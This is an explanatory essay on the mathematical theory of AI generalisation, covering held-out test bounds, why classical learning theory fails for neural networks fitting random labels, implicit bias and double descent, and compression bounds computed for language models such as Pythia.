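# Mathematical foundations of AI: what theory contributes to reliability and understanding, and how funding it is justified

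## Explanation, prediction and guarantee: what theory is asked to provide

The mathematical foundations of artificial intelligence are the definitions, theorems and tested formulas that researchers use to try to account for what trained systems do. The subject draws on statistics, probability, optimisation and theoretical computer science. It is as old as machine learning, and the first mathematical models of neurons date from the mid-twentieth century. Its most studied object today is the neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic, and training such networks is called deep learning.

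Engineers build the most capable AI systems largely by trying things and measuring what happens. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a real theory is coming, but grants that for now it plays little role in daily work. The organisers of *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI*, a 2026 workshop at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, likewise wrote that recent generative AI had advanced largely without the theory their community had developed. They nonetheless want theory to help trace a model's behaviour to its training data, distinguish machine-made content from human work, and make systems safe. A theorem that helps with one of these tasks may be no use for another.

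### How training works

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the word "frog". The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on examples with known right answers (the training data). Nobody has to write these answers down for a language model, because text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the right answer at each point is the next token in the text. The loss is then the average surprise per token, which is higher when the model gave the right token a lower probability.

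The usual way to reduce the loss is gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. It then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Suppose there is only one weight, w, and the loss is w². At w = 3 the slope is 6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 2.4. The slope there is 4.8, so the next step moves the weight to 1.92, and further steps bring it closer to zero, where the loss is smallest. Real training updates all the weights at once, many thousands of times, usually with a small random batch of examples at each step. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the engineer chooses before training begins.

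Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. Training is still hard to understand because so many parts interact and because nobody has found a simple way to describe the structure of the data.

A model must also generalise, which means performing well on data that played no part in training. A model with a low training loss could have memorised its examples and fail on everything else. Developers therefore hold some data back as test data and measure the error there. When many groups compete on one public test set, it becomes a benchmark, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the dominant method for evaluating machine learning models. Developers can already learn a great deal from these measurements, so the case for theory has to rest on what it adds to them.

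### Four contributions

Theory can provide explanations. Small changes to the size of a network's initial weights or outputs can make it learn in very different ways, and for a long time this was merely a nuisance. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 artificial neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When the experimenters multiplied the large network's output by 30, its weights hardly changed during training, although the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights changed a lot and lined up with the three neurons. This happens because a large multiplier lets tiny changes in the weights correct the output, whereas a small multiplier requires much larger changes.

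A quantitative prediction gives a number that an experiment can contradict. If we picture the loss as a landscape over the weights, its sharpness is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. In a bowl-shaped valley with curvature s, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the bottom by (1 − ηs). If s is greater than 2/η, that factor is below −1, so every step overshoots and lands further away than it started. In experiments on ordinary networks trained on all the data at every step, the sharpness climbs to about 2/η and hovers there, and training does not blow up as the bowl model would suggest. A learning rate of 0.02 gives a plateau near 100, and a rate of 0.01 gives one near 200. Later work found that the sharpness stops climbing because real loss landscapes are not perfect bowls and the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter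 ground.

A guarantee is a bound, a proved upper or lower limit on some quantity that usually holds with a stated probability. The simplest example comes from the held-out test, which is worked through below.

Finally, theory can prove that something is impossible. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, rules out any learning method that generalises on completely arbitrary data. If a method for answering yes-or-no questions scores 90 per cent under one labelling of the unseen cases, it scores 10 per cent under the opposite labelling, so every method averages 50 per cent over all possible labellings, the same as tossing a coin. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) concludes that no one can guarantee low error on new data without making some assumption about the world. The theorem doesn't prevent learning in practice, because real photographs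 and sentences are far from arbitrary, but it does mean that any account of why networks succeed has to mention the data.

A result can provide one of these contributions without the others. A hospital that knows why the output multiplier matters still does not know how often its network will misread a scan. Conversely, a test on fresh data can certify a network's error rate without explaining how the network works. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) show a similar separation within learning theory. Its classical guarantees must hold for every possible source of data, but a method can do well on the data that actually occur without any such guarantee. They also object that several popular explanations of this success appeal to the "simplicity" of the trained model without a theorem that connects simplicity in that sense to low error.

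*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* separates guarantees on the error from guarantees on the generalisation gap, which is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. A classifier that tosses a coin has an expected gap of zero but is wrong half the time, so a small gap means a small error on new data only when the training error is also small.

### The held-out test

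Suppose a developer finishes an image classifier, tests it on 10,000 fresh photographs and counts 500 mistakes. The measured error is 5 per cent. What the developer would like to know is the true error, the probability of a mistake on a new photograph from the same source. It could be higher, since the 10,000 may by luck have been easy ones. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how much luck can do. In the form given by Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a university textbook, it reads, for n independent test examples and any margin ε:

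probability that (true error − measured error) ≥ ε is at most e^(−2nε²)

To use it, choose an acceptable risk δ of being misled, set it equal to the right-hand side and solve for the margin:

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00015, whose square root is 0.0122. The developer can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the true error is at most about 6.2 per cent, which is 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. (Limiting deviations in both directions widens the margin to about 1.4 points.) The 95 per cent refers to the draw of the test set, because the true error is a fixed number. At most one test set in twenty would lead the developer to set the limit too low.

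Confidence is easier to increase than precision. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent widens the margin only to 1.9 points, but halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The proof applies an exponential function to the deviation. This turns large deviations into very large numbers, so they must be rare if the average of the exponentiated deviation is small. Because the examples are independent, that average splits into a product with one factor per example. Each factor has a known upper bound, because a single example can contribute only a 0 or a 1. Multiplying these bounds and choosing the best scale for the exponential gives e^(−2nε²). Without independence the product step fails, and Seldin notes that the conclusion can then be false.

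The formula contains no information about the model, such as its size, its design or how it learned, so the same 1.2 points apply to a network with a trillion weights and to a simple handwritten rule. The guarantee therefore can't explain why a model performs as it does, but it can be used very widely. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021), for example, uses it to set a lower bound on the accuracy of a fixed network.

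The formula does not depend on the source of the data either. It holds for every possible source, so it is a worst-case statement, meaning one that covers all inputs or all datasets, including the most difficult. An average-case statement concerns typical ones. This bound combines the two, because it is worst-case over sources of data but the error rate it limits is an average over inputs. If one photograph in twenty is taken at night, a classifier with a true error of 5 per cent could misclassify every night photograph.

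Worst-case bounds tend to be loose, and Hoeffding's inequality is very loose for rare failures. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) considers how to establish that a system gives ridiculous answers less than 0.052 per cent of the time. Its test needs fewer than 10,000 samples because it uses an inequality that is sharper for probabilities near zero. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 5.5 million samples, even if none of the sampled answers were ridiculous.

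*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) shows why the formula for test data can't simply be applied to the training set. For any one model, few datasets are misleading. But training picks the model after seeing the dataset, and may pick one for which that dataset is misleading. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by giving each candidate one trial shot. If enough poor archers try, one of them will hit the bullseye. Guarantees can be computed from training data, but they require more advanced mathematical tools.

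### What breaks the guarantee

The 1.2-point figure depends on three assumptions: the test examples are independent of one another, they come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use, and the model was fixed before the test. A distribution here is a source of data with its own frequencies of inputs and right answers.

Independence usually fails during data collection. If a hospital supplies 100 nearly identical scans from each of 100 patients, the scans amount in effect to only 100 cases, which gives a margin of 12 points.

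Deployment breaks the assumption that test data and later inputs come from the same source. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Cameras, patients and slang change, and some users look for inputs that make the system fail. Suppose that one input in ten comes from a source the test never sampled. The model might get all of those wrong, so the best available limit in the example rises from 6.2 per cent to nearly 16 per cent. Chance variation in the test sample is a minor concern by comparison. A system can also cause the shift itself. In Seldin's example, a model predicts congestion on a network link, operators reroute traffic according to its predictions, and the predictions stop being true. A larger test set from the original source would not solve any of these problems.

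The assumption researchers most often violate is that the model is fixed. A developer who compares 1,000 models on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best must widen the margin to 2.2 points. That margin holds only if the developer chose all 1,000 candidates without looking at earlier results. In practice, people look at the results, adjust their models and test again. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt recalls that practitioners put test sets on the internet, although the advice from statistics was to lock them in a vault.

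How much harm comes from reusing a test set is less clear than the theory suggests. Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that repeated, adaptive use of a held-out set can easily lead to overfitting, where models fit the accidents of that set. Seldin asserts that this has happened to many popular public datasets. But Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants tune their models against a public ranking and a separate test set, used once, decides the result. This is reassuring about competitions but less so about language models, which train on internet text that may include the test questions. Updating a model after release raises a simpler problem, because the new version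 is a different function that the old test does not cover.

Hardt also observes that, on image benchmarks, the ranking of models carries over well from one dataset to another, while the accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. Hoeffding's inequality is about the accuracy figure, and it does not guarantee that the ranking will hold once the dataset changes.

It makes sense to ask the same questions about any theoretical result in AI: what did the researchers prove, about which object, under which assumptions, and who has used it? The question about the object is easy to skip, but much theory concerns networks of infinite width, infinitely small training steps or labels without errors. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) says that such work gains precision from its assumptions, but that nobody knows whether it holds outside them until somebody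 tests it. Asking who has used a result separates those that changed how someone builds or checks a system from those that only other theorists have needed.

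## Networks that fit random labels: why classical learning theory fell short

A held-out test certifies one model that the developer fixed beforehand. Classical learning theory, most of which dates from between the 1970s and the early 2000s, aims to limit the true error using the training data alone, even though training chooses its model after seeing them. Its main tool is uniform convergence. Theorists look for a margin ε that covers every model in some class simultaneously:

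with probability at least 1 − δ, |true error − training error| ≤ ε for every model in the class

If this holds, it makes no difference which model training chooses.

### Measuring the size of a class

The margin has to grow with the variety of models in the class. For a finite class of N models, Hoeffding's inequality gives this margin in the direction that matters most, where the true error is the larger of the two:

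ε = √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With the 10,000 examples used earlier, going from 1,000 models to a million widens the margin only from 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points. But a neural network with 1,649,402 weights, stored at 32 bits each, has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the formula then gives a margin of 1,900 percentage points.

Many of those settings give identical answers, so counting every setting overcounts. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways a class of rules can label a set of points. The VC dimension, named after them, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that answer "yes" to every number above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1. Such a rule can give a single number either label, but no cut-off gives "yes" to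 the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger. Straight lines that divide a plane in two have a VC dimension of 3, because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen.

With VC dimension d, the margin is of order √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. In common networks, d is at least roughly the number of weights. For the network above, √(1,649,402 / 50,000) is about 5.7, but an error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning true but too weak to be informative. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 165 million images.

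A vacuous bound does not imply that a network will fail on new data. Even a tight VC bound describes only the worst possible source of data, and photographs may be a much easier one. The essay *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, therefore goes too far when it states that if the VC results were tight, no network with even 100,000 weights should be of any use on new data.

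Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Each training input gets a random label, +1 or −1, and the model that best matches these labels is the one with the highest average of label times output. The class's score is this highest average, averaged again over many random labellings. A class with a single model scores 0, since its matches and mismatches cancel on average. A class with two models, "always +1" and "always −1", scores about 0.08 on 100 inputs, because one of the two will match whichever label came up more often. A class that can reproduce any labelling scores 1, the maximum. The bound on the true error is the training error plus twice this score plus a small term, so a score near 1 makes the bound useless.

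### The random-label experiment

By 2016 theorists knew these bounds were vacuous for networks and hoped to find a finer measure by which networks would count as simple. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran a test that eliminated many of the candidate measures. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". Then they trained standard networks on these data with unchanged hyperparameters.

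One of these was a small version of Inception, an image network, with the 1,649,402 weights used in the sums above. Trained on the true labels without special measures against overfitting, it classified 100 per cent of the training images and 85.75 per cent of the test images correctly. Trained on random labels, it again reached 100 per cent on the training images, but only 9.78 per cent on the test images, about what guessing among ten categories would achieve. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. Networks also fitted images of pure random noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

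Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples, where d is the number of values in each input. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is 102,352 weights, a sixteenth as many as Inception had.

The experiment rules out explanations based on a bound that covers every model in the class and every possible labelling. Such a bound must also hold for random labels, where the true error was about 90 points above the training error, so it can never be lower than about 0.90. That is too loose to explain the gap of only 14 points with the true labels. Bounds based on the VC dimension or the Rademacher complexity of the full class fail in this way because neither measure depends on the labels.

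Uniform stability fails too. An algorithm is uniformly stable if swapping one training example for another never changes the loss on any test point by more than a small amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this concerns only the model the algorithm outputs, so there is no need to control a whole class of models. But the definition covers all datasets, including randomly labelled ones, and a network that memorises random labels depends heavily on each example.

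The experiments also undermined the idea that networks generalise because engineers restrain them. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and random cropping of the images together raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. Such measures mattered more on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent without them, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these restraints help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that a proof that training converges may reveal nothing about performance on new data, because gradient descent also reduces the loss on random labels.

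The random-label test does not rule out measures that depend on the labels or on the trained weights. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reviews one that has the form √(yᵀH⁻¹y / n), where y is the list of labels, H is a table of similarities between the training inputs, and n is the number of training examples. It tends to be small when similar inputs have similar labels, and large when the labels are random. The theory behind it assumes networks so wide that their weights barely change during training.

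The random-label test is also a useful check on new bounds. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports upper limits on the true error of 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million weights, including a limit of 0.3 for a network with a measured error of 0.2. The computable bound is the training error plus a term that depends on how the examples are spread over regions of the data space, not on the trained network. For a network that had memorised random ImageNet labels, the training error would be near zero and the added term would be much the same small number, so the bound would fall far below the true error of 99.9 per cent. The bound as stated therefore cannot hold for every network scored on its own training data.

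### Restricting the class to what training finds

After 2016 many theorists turned to bounds that use the trained weights. A typical bound multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input, includes how far the weights have moved from their starting values, and divides by the margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the runner-up's. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights on one example at a time and stopping once 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, but the bounds rose as m^0.68, so with 16 times the data the error fell by a factor of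 3.3 and the bounds grew by a factor of 6.6. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

They then proved, for a constructed example, that no bound based on uniform convergence could work, even if the class contained only models that training produces, all with a tiny true error.

Each input in the example consists of a short signal, which points in opposite directions for classes +1 and −1, and a list of random noise values that far outnumber the training examples. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent. Signal and noise then both contribute to the score it gives each input. In Nagarajan and Kolter's settings, the signal always contributes 4 towards the right answer. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 more, because the weights now contain a copy of that example's noise. On a new input, the noise resembles none of the stored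 copies and adds almost nothing. The classifier is therefore right on its training data, with a score of about 36, and on nearly all new data, with a score of about 4.

Suppose we reverse the sign of every noise value in the training set. The signal still contributes 4, but the noise now contributes −32, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Since positive and negative noise are equally likely, the reversed dataset is as likely as the original. Uniform convergence lets us exclude a small fraction δ of datasets, but we must exclude the same ones for every model, and nearly every dataset is the reverse of some other. We therefore have to cover a model whose true error is close to 0 but whose error on an ordinary dataset is 1, so the margin cannot be much below 1.

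Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in an ordinary network. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as they increased the training set from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the trained network misclassified all of them. Its decision boundary ran between the spheres in most places but bulged around the training points. They conjectured that large networks generally learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but intricate on a small one.

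*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) credits Nagarajan and Kolter with proving that any uniform bound over a fixed set of models must be vacuous in deep learning, but their theorem covers only particular constructed problems. They left open whether uniform convergence might work for networks trained with weight decay. The theorem also concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far a model's error on a dataset can be above or below its error in use. Those bounds fail because a model can do badly on one odd dataset and well in use, a mismatch that is harmless in practice. One-sided bounds could in principle ignore it, but Nagarajan and Kolter showed that existing PAC-Bayes bounds, usually presented as one-sided, run into the same obstacle.

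Some theorists defended uniform convergence by applying it to a different object. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replaced the trained model with a surrogate, for example the model that training would have produced if the labels had contained no noise. Uniform convergence works for the surrogate, and a separate argument limits the difference between the surrogate and the trained model. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) considered only models that fit the training data perfectly, which excludes the problem case of a good model paired with a dataset it gets wrong. For linear regression on Gaussian data, this approach recovered known results about when such models predict well. Both papers repair the method for problems simple enough to solve by hand, but neither extends to realistic networks.

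*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that when a model has more than enough weights to fit its data, no bound computed from the training set and the trained model can be close to the true error for all algorithms and all sources of data. Even a bound that also depends on the algorithm cannot be tight for every source if the algorithm does well on certain sources. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, avoiding this limit requires assumptions about the data.

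### How a model can fit noise and still predict well

When a model has more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the model's predictions on new data depend on which one training reaches. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some of these solutions rather than others, even though the loss does not favour them.

The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and one training equation, 2a + b = 5, which has infinitely many solutions, such as (0, 5), (2.5, 0) and (10, −15). The loss is (2a + b − 5)². Its slope is 4(2a + b − 5) for a and 2(2a + b − 5) for b, so each step of gradient descent changes a by twice as much as b. Starting from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.05, the weights move to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), then (1.75, 0.875), and approach (2, 1). This solution has the smallest sum of squares, 5, compared with 25 for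 (0, 5) and 6.25 for (2.5, 0). Gradient descent can reach a different solution from another starting point. From (0, 2.5), it approaches (1, 3).

The same holds for any linear model with a squared loss that starts from zero. Gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and the only perfect fit it can build this way is the one with the smallest weights. Zhang and colleagues computed this solution for MNIST, using a version of the model that compares images in pairs, and got a test error of 1.2 per cent without adding anything to limit overfitting. They also found that the size of the weights is a poor guide to test error. When they preprocessed the images with a standard filter, the size of the smallest solution grew from about 220 to 390, yet its error halved to 0.6 per cent.

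Small solutions help to explain benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts well. Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this happens in linear regression. As Negrea and colleagues restate the conditions, the inputs must vary strongly in far fewer directions than there are examples, and weakly in far more. Ten strong directions, a million weak ones and 1,000 examples would qualify, provided that the total variation in the weak directions is not too large. The model learns the signal from the strong directions and spreads its fit to the noise across the weak ones, where it has little effect on predictions for new inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier stores its noise in much the same way. Overfitting did more harm in the random-label experiment. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all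 of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share corrupted.

In double descent, the test error first falls as a model grows, because the model captures more of the pattern. It then rises as the model begins to fit noise, peaks near the size at which a perfect fit to the training data first becomes possible, and falls again beyond that point. Linear regression on 100 noisy measurements, with d random features of equal strength, shows why. The noise adds to the test error its own variance multiplied by d/(99 − d) if d is below 99, and by 100/(d − 101) if d is above 101. The multiplier is about 1 with 50 features, 10 with 90, 11 with 110, and 0.1 with 1,000. Near 100 features there is essentially only one perfect fit, and it needs huge weights to match the noise. With 1,000 features there are many perfect fits, and the smallest of them has modest weights. The total error also includes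 whatever signal the model misses, so a bigger model is not always better.

### Whether a mystery remains

Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that none of this required new theory. He points out that physicists described double descent in 1989, thirty years before it became a prominent topic in machine learning. He also reproduces the phenomena without neural networks. One model is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits simple data with its low-order terms and uses higher-order terms only when the data require them, so it generalises from structured data and can still fit pure noise exactly. Gaussian processes, a classical statistical method, fit partly random CIFAR-10 labels and lose accuracy gradually, as networks do.

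Wilson calls the common ingredient a soft inductive bias: the model can represent almost anything but tends towards simple solutions. Older bounds, known as PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, can account for this bias. They assign each possible model a probability before anyone sees the data. The margin then depends on ln(1/P) instead of ln N, where P is the probability assigned to the chosen model. The size of the class therefore doesn't widen the margin if training ends at a model with a large P. These bounds pass the random-label test because a network that has memorised random labels is not simple, so its P is small and its margin is wide.

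He also doubts that gradient descent is the reason training finds good solutions. In experiments he cites, researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training data, and the resulting networks were competitive with normally trained ones. He interprets this to mean that solutions that generalise vastly outnumber those that do not, and increasingly so in larger networks.

Wilson is right that the random-label experiment discredited some measures of complexity but not others. But bounds of this kind confirm that a trained network is simple without explaining why training produces simple networks. Wilson himself calls larger models' stronger preference for simple solutions an open question, and says that understanding of how scale affects it is at an early stage. Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection to appeals to simplicity has less force here, because these bounds do connect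 simplicity, measured by description length, to low error.

Other writers consider the central question unanswered. The sequel to the LessWrong essay, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, concludes that an explanation would have to depend on both the algorithm and the data much more closely than the 2017 bounds did, and that nobody has found one. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) doubts that any single classical mechanism accounts for all observed generalisation, and calls for a theorem that would separate the cases stability explains from those it cannot. The solved cases are slowly becoming more realistic, however. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) lists recent work on the implicit bias of Muon, a newer training method, and on benign overfitting in transformers, the type of network behind language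 models.

The two sides disagree more about what would count as an explanation than about the mathematics. Wilson adequately answers whether large networks contradict statistics, but neither side gives an engineer much help in predicting how well a particular network will generalise. Much of the dispute also concerns models with more weights than training examples, and Wilson notes that many language models are not of this kind.

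## Compression bounds: provable generalisation for language models

The PAC-Bayes and compression bounds that Wilson relies on are tighter for simpler models. Since 2023 several groups have used such bounds to compute informative limits for language models, some with billions of weights. It is less clear whether these limits are useful in practice, because an ordinary held-out test usually gives better numbers.

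### From short descriptions to low error

The derivation needs only Hoeffding's inequality and a way to divide the allowed probability of failure among the candidate models. For a single model h chosen before seeing the m independent training examples, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by ε or more is at most e^(−2mε²). Training can pick any candidate, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once.

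The union bound makes this possible. By this rule, the chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. If the total acceptable risk is δ, each model can have its own share, provided that the shares add up to no more than δ. Equal shares of δ/N lead to the margin for a finite class, with its ln N, but unequal shares are just as valid. Suppose that before seeing any data we give every model h a number P(h), with a total of at most 1, and allow it a risk of δ × P(h). Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h simultaneously:

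true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

P is the prior, and the only strict requirement is that it not depend on the training data. It need not express anyone's beliefs, and a poor choice makes the bound loose but never false.

Description length gives a convenient prior. Suppose a code assigns each model a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Leon Kraft proved in 1949 that the sum of 2^(−length) over all the models is then at most 1, so we can set P(h) = 2^(−L), where L is the length of h's string. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes L × ln 2, or about 0.69 L. A model with a low training error and a short description must therefore have a low true error, because there are few short descriptions and one of them is very unlikely to fit a large dataset by accident.

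With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 95 per cent confidence, a margin of 10 percentage points requires a network that can be described in at most about 1,440 bits. The uncompressed Inception network takes 53 million. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten categories almost certainly has no description shorter than about 166,000 bits, because the labels contain that much information. Its margin is then at least 107 percentage points, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for it.

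PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this to predictors whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution Q. The penalty ln(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Spreading Q widely can lower the penalty, because a weight that can vary a good deal without harming the predictions doesn't need to be specified to many digits.

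### From handwritten digits to text

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first informative error bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They used a two-class version of the MNIST digits. Starting from a normally trained network, they replaced each weight with a bell curve of possible values, then used gradient descent to adjust the curves' centres and widths to minimise the bound. The finished predictor draws new weights from the curves for every prediction. The bounds on its error were between 16 and 22 per cent, whereas a bound computed from held-out data was about 3 per cent. Langford and Caruana had tried the same approach in 2001 on networks with two hidden units.

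Text brings further difficulties. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, the loss has no upper limit, and language models have far more weights than image classifiers. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the dependence by treating whole documents as the examples, since documents can be drawn independently. To limit the loss they smoothed the predictions. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a small number α, each token's probability becomes

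(1 − α) × the model's probability + α/V

No token then has a probability below α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log(V/α). To shorten the model's description, Lotfi and colleagues trained only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random projection expands into changes to all the weights. They obtained informative bounds for models with more than 800 million weights, and the bounds were better for larger models. They took this as evidence against the idea that large models are merely better at reciting their training data.

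The method counts each training document as one example, and modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. With so few examples, the bound is useful only if the model has a very short description. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), this requires compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely harms its performance. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), by an overlapping team, therefore counts individual tokens instead, since a document often contains thousands of them.

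### A bound on the next token

Finzi and colleagues refined the token-level approach. For example, the training data might contain "she put the cup on the" followed by "table". If the next word were drawn again from the distribution of real text, given the same context, it might be "table" or "shelf". The model has an expected loss over these possible continuations and an actual loss on the word in the data. The bound limits the difference between the two losses, averaged over every position in the training data. A model that had merely memorised "table" would have a low actual loss but a high expected loss.

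Tokens depend on one another, which rules out Hoeffding's inequality, so the proof uses a martingale instead. At each position, the difference between the actual and the expected loss averages zero given the earlier tokens. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The proof again multiplies one factor per example, but each factor now only needs an average of at most 1 given the past. The average of the whole product is then also at most 1, so the product is rarely large.

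The cost of the description appears as C, the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens. (A nat is about 1.44 bits, and a loss of x nats corresponds to a probability of e^(−x) for the right token.) If the model has N weights, stored at b bits each, and D training tokens, then apart from a negligible extra term

C = (N/D) × b × ln 2

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points* used a martingale inequality whose main term grows with √C. Finzi and colleagues derived one that also takes account of how much the loss varies from token to token, and in their version the main term grows with C itself. Since C is well below 1, that is a considerable improvement. The result reads:

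expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

Σ measures the variation in the loss, and the quantisation gap is the rise in training loss when we round the weights to b bits. To illustrate the sizes of these terms, Finzi and colleagues use a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, which is roughly the most efficient ratio for a given amount of computing. They round C to 1/9 and ln V to 11.

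| Term | Where it comes from | Size in nats |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | length of the description, times the loss of a uniform guess | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | variation in the loss between tokens, with Σ about 0.1 | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | smoothing of the predictions | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap | rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.82 |

The training loss in such a case is about 2 nats, so the expected loss is at most about 3.8. A model with a loss of 2 nats typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 7. The bound guarantees about 1 in 45, compared with 1 in 50,000 for a uniform guess. It is therefore far from vacuous, but it is loose, because measurements show that language models trained on text with little repetition have a gap between training and expected loss that is tiny compared with the loss itself.

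Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and public training data. They took the version of each model saved when it had seen about 20 tokens per weight, and rounded its weights to 4 bits. They left out the 12-billion model because the rounding did not work properly on it. Among the others, the bound improved with size, largely because the training loss fell. The variation Σ also fell, from about 0.75 at 70 million weights to 0.3 at 7 billion according to their fitted curve, so the value of 0.1 in the worked example is somewhat optimistic. But the two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), add up to about 2 nats at 4 bits per weight and do not shrink as models grow.

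For those terms to shrink, larger models would have to contain less information per training token. Finzi and colleagues argue that they do. They estimate a model's information by considering how someone could send the training data token by token, while sender and receiver train identical copies of the model on what has been sent so far. The total length of the message is the area under the training-loss curve. Sending the same data with the finished model would take a shorter message, and the difference is an estimate of how much information the model has absorbed. For Pythia, this estimate grows with roughly the square root of the model's size, while the number of weights times the bits per weight grows in proportion to it. The new estimate is still the larger of the two for every Pythia model, and would become smaller only at 20 to 30 billion weights. It is also not a strict upper limit,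 because nobody can compute the shortest possible encoding of the data given the model. The title's claim that models "provably" generalise better with scale therefore depends on an estimate and on the assumption that loss curves keep their present shape.

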